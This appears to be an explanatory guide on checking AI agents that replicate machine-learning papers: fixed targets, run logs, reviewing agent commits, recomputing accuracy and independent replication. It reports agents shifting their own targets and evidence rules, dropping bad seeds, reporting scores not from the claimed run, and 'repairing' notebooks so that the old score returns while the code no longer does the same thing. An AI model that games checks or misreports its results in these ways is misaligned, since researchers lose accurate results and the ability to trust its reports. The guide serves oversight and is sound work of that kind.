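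*Targets are best set beforehand.* *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes a workflow in which an agent must list each claim as a target, link it to saved output and pass a set of checks before it may finish. In 12 runs on four papers, the agents matched all 158 targets. But across repeated runs on the same paper, they set different targets and used different rules for accepting evidence. The perfect score therefore shows that the records are complete, but is weak evidence about the papers themselves. The engineer's plan already fixes the claims, margins and seeds, so the engineer only has to keep the agent from changing that file.

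*Every run is worth logging.* Hugging Face's tool records the exact command, output, exit code and duration. The guide also requires entrants to publish their scripts, data and checkpoints. The full record of the agent's session was optional, except for two special prizes, but it is worth keeping because it is often the only evidence of runs the agent tried and dropped.

*Read the changes.* The engineer can store the evaluation script where the agent can't write to it, and sort the remaining commits by what they affect:

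| Edit by the agent | Decision |
|---|---|
| Rename the argument `async` so that the script starts | Accept |
| Move the learning-rate schedule after the optimizer's step | Accept, and list it in the report |
| Raise the batch size to 1,024 to save time | Reject, or report as a separate experiment |
| Drop a seed that scored badly | Reject unless the plan's exclusion rule covers it |
| Report the best epoch instead of the last | Reject for the main claim |

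Reading an agent's code takes longer than it should, because agents often write more code than the task needs. Falck's team asked researchers who wrote four of the original papers to review Faraday's versions of their figures. They praised parts of the work, but one complaint was about unnecessarily convoluted calculations. Reading the code is still necessary, because when language models repaired old Kaggle notebooks, many of the repairs reached the old score with code that no longer did the same thing.

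The engineer can check the accuracy an agent reports by recomputing it. The agent saves the networks' predictions for every test image, and the engineer calculates the accuracy from them with a ten-line script. This catches most scores that didn't come from the claimed run. Retraining one seed from the final commit on a clean machine catches predictions that didn't come from training.

A second agent should repeat the work independently, starting from the same plan and an empty folder, without the first agent's code or notes. It should preferably be a different model, because two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If their results differ, the engineer compares the agents' settings before running anything else. For the parameter value 2/3, this comparison would have shown immediately that only one agent had tested the disputed point.
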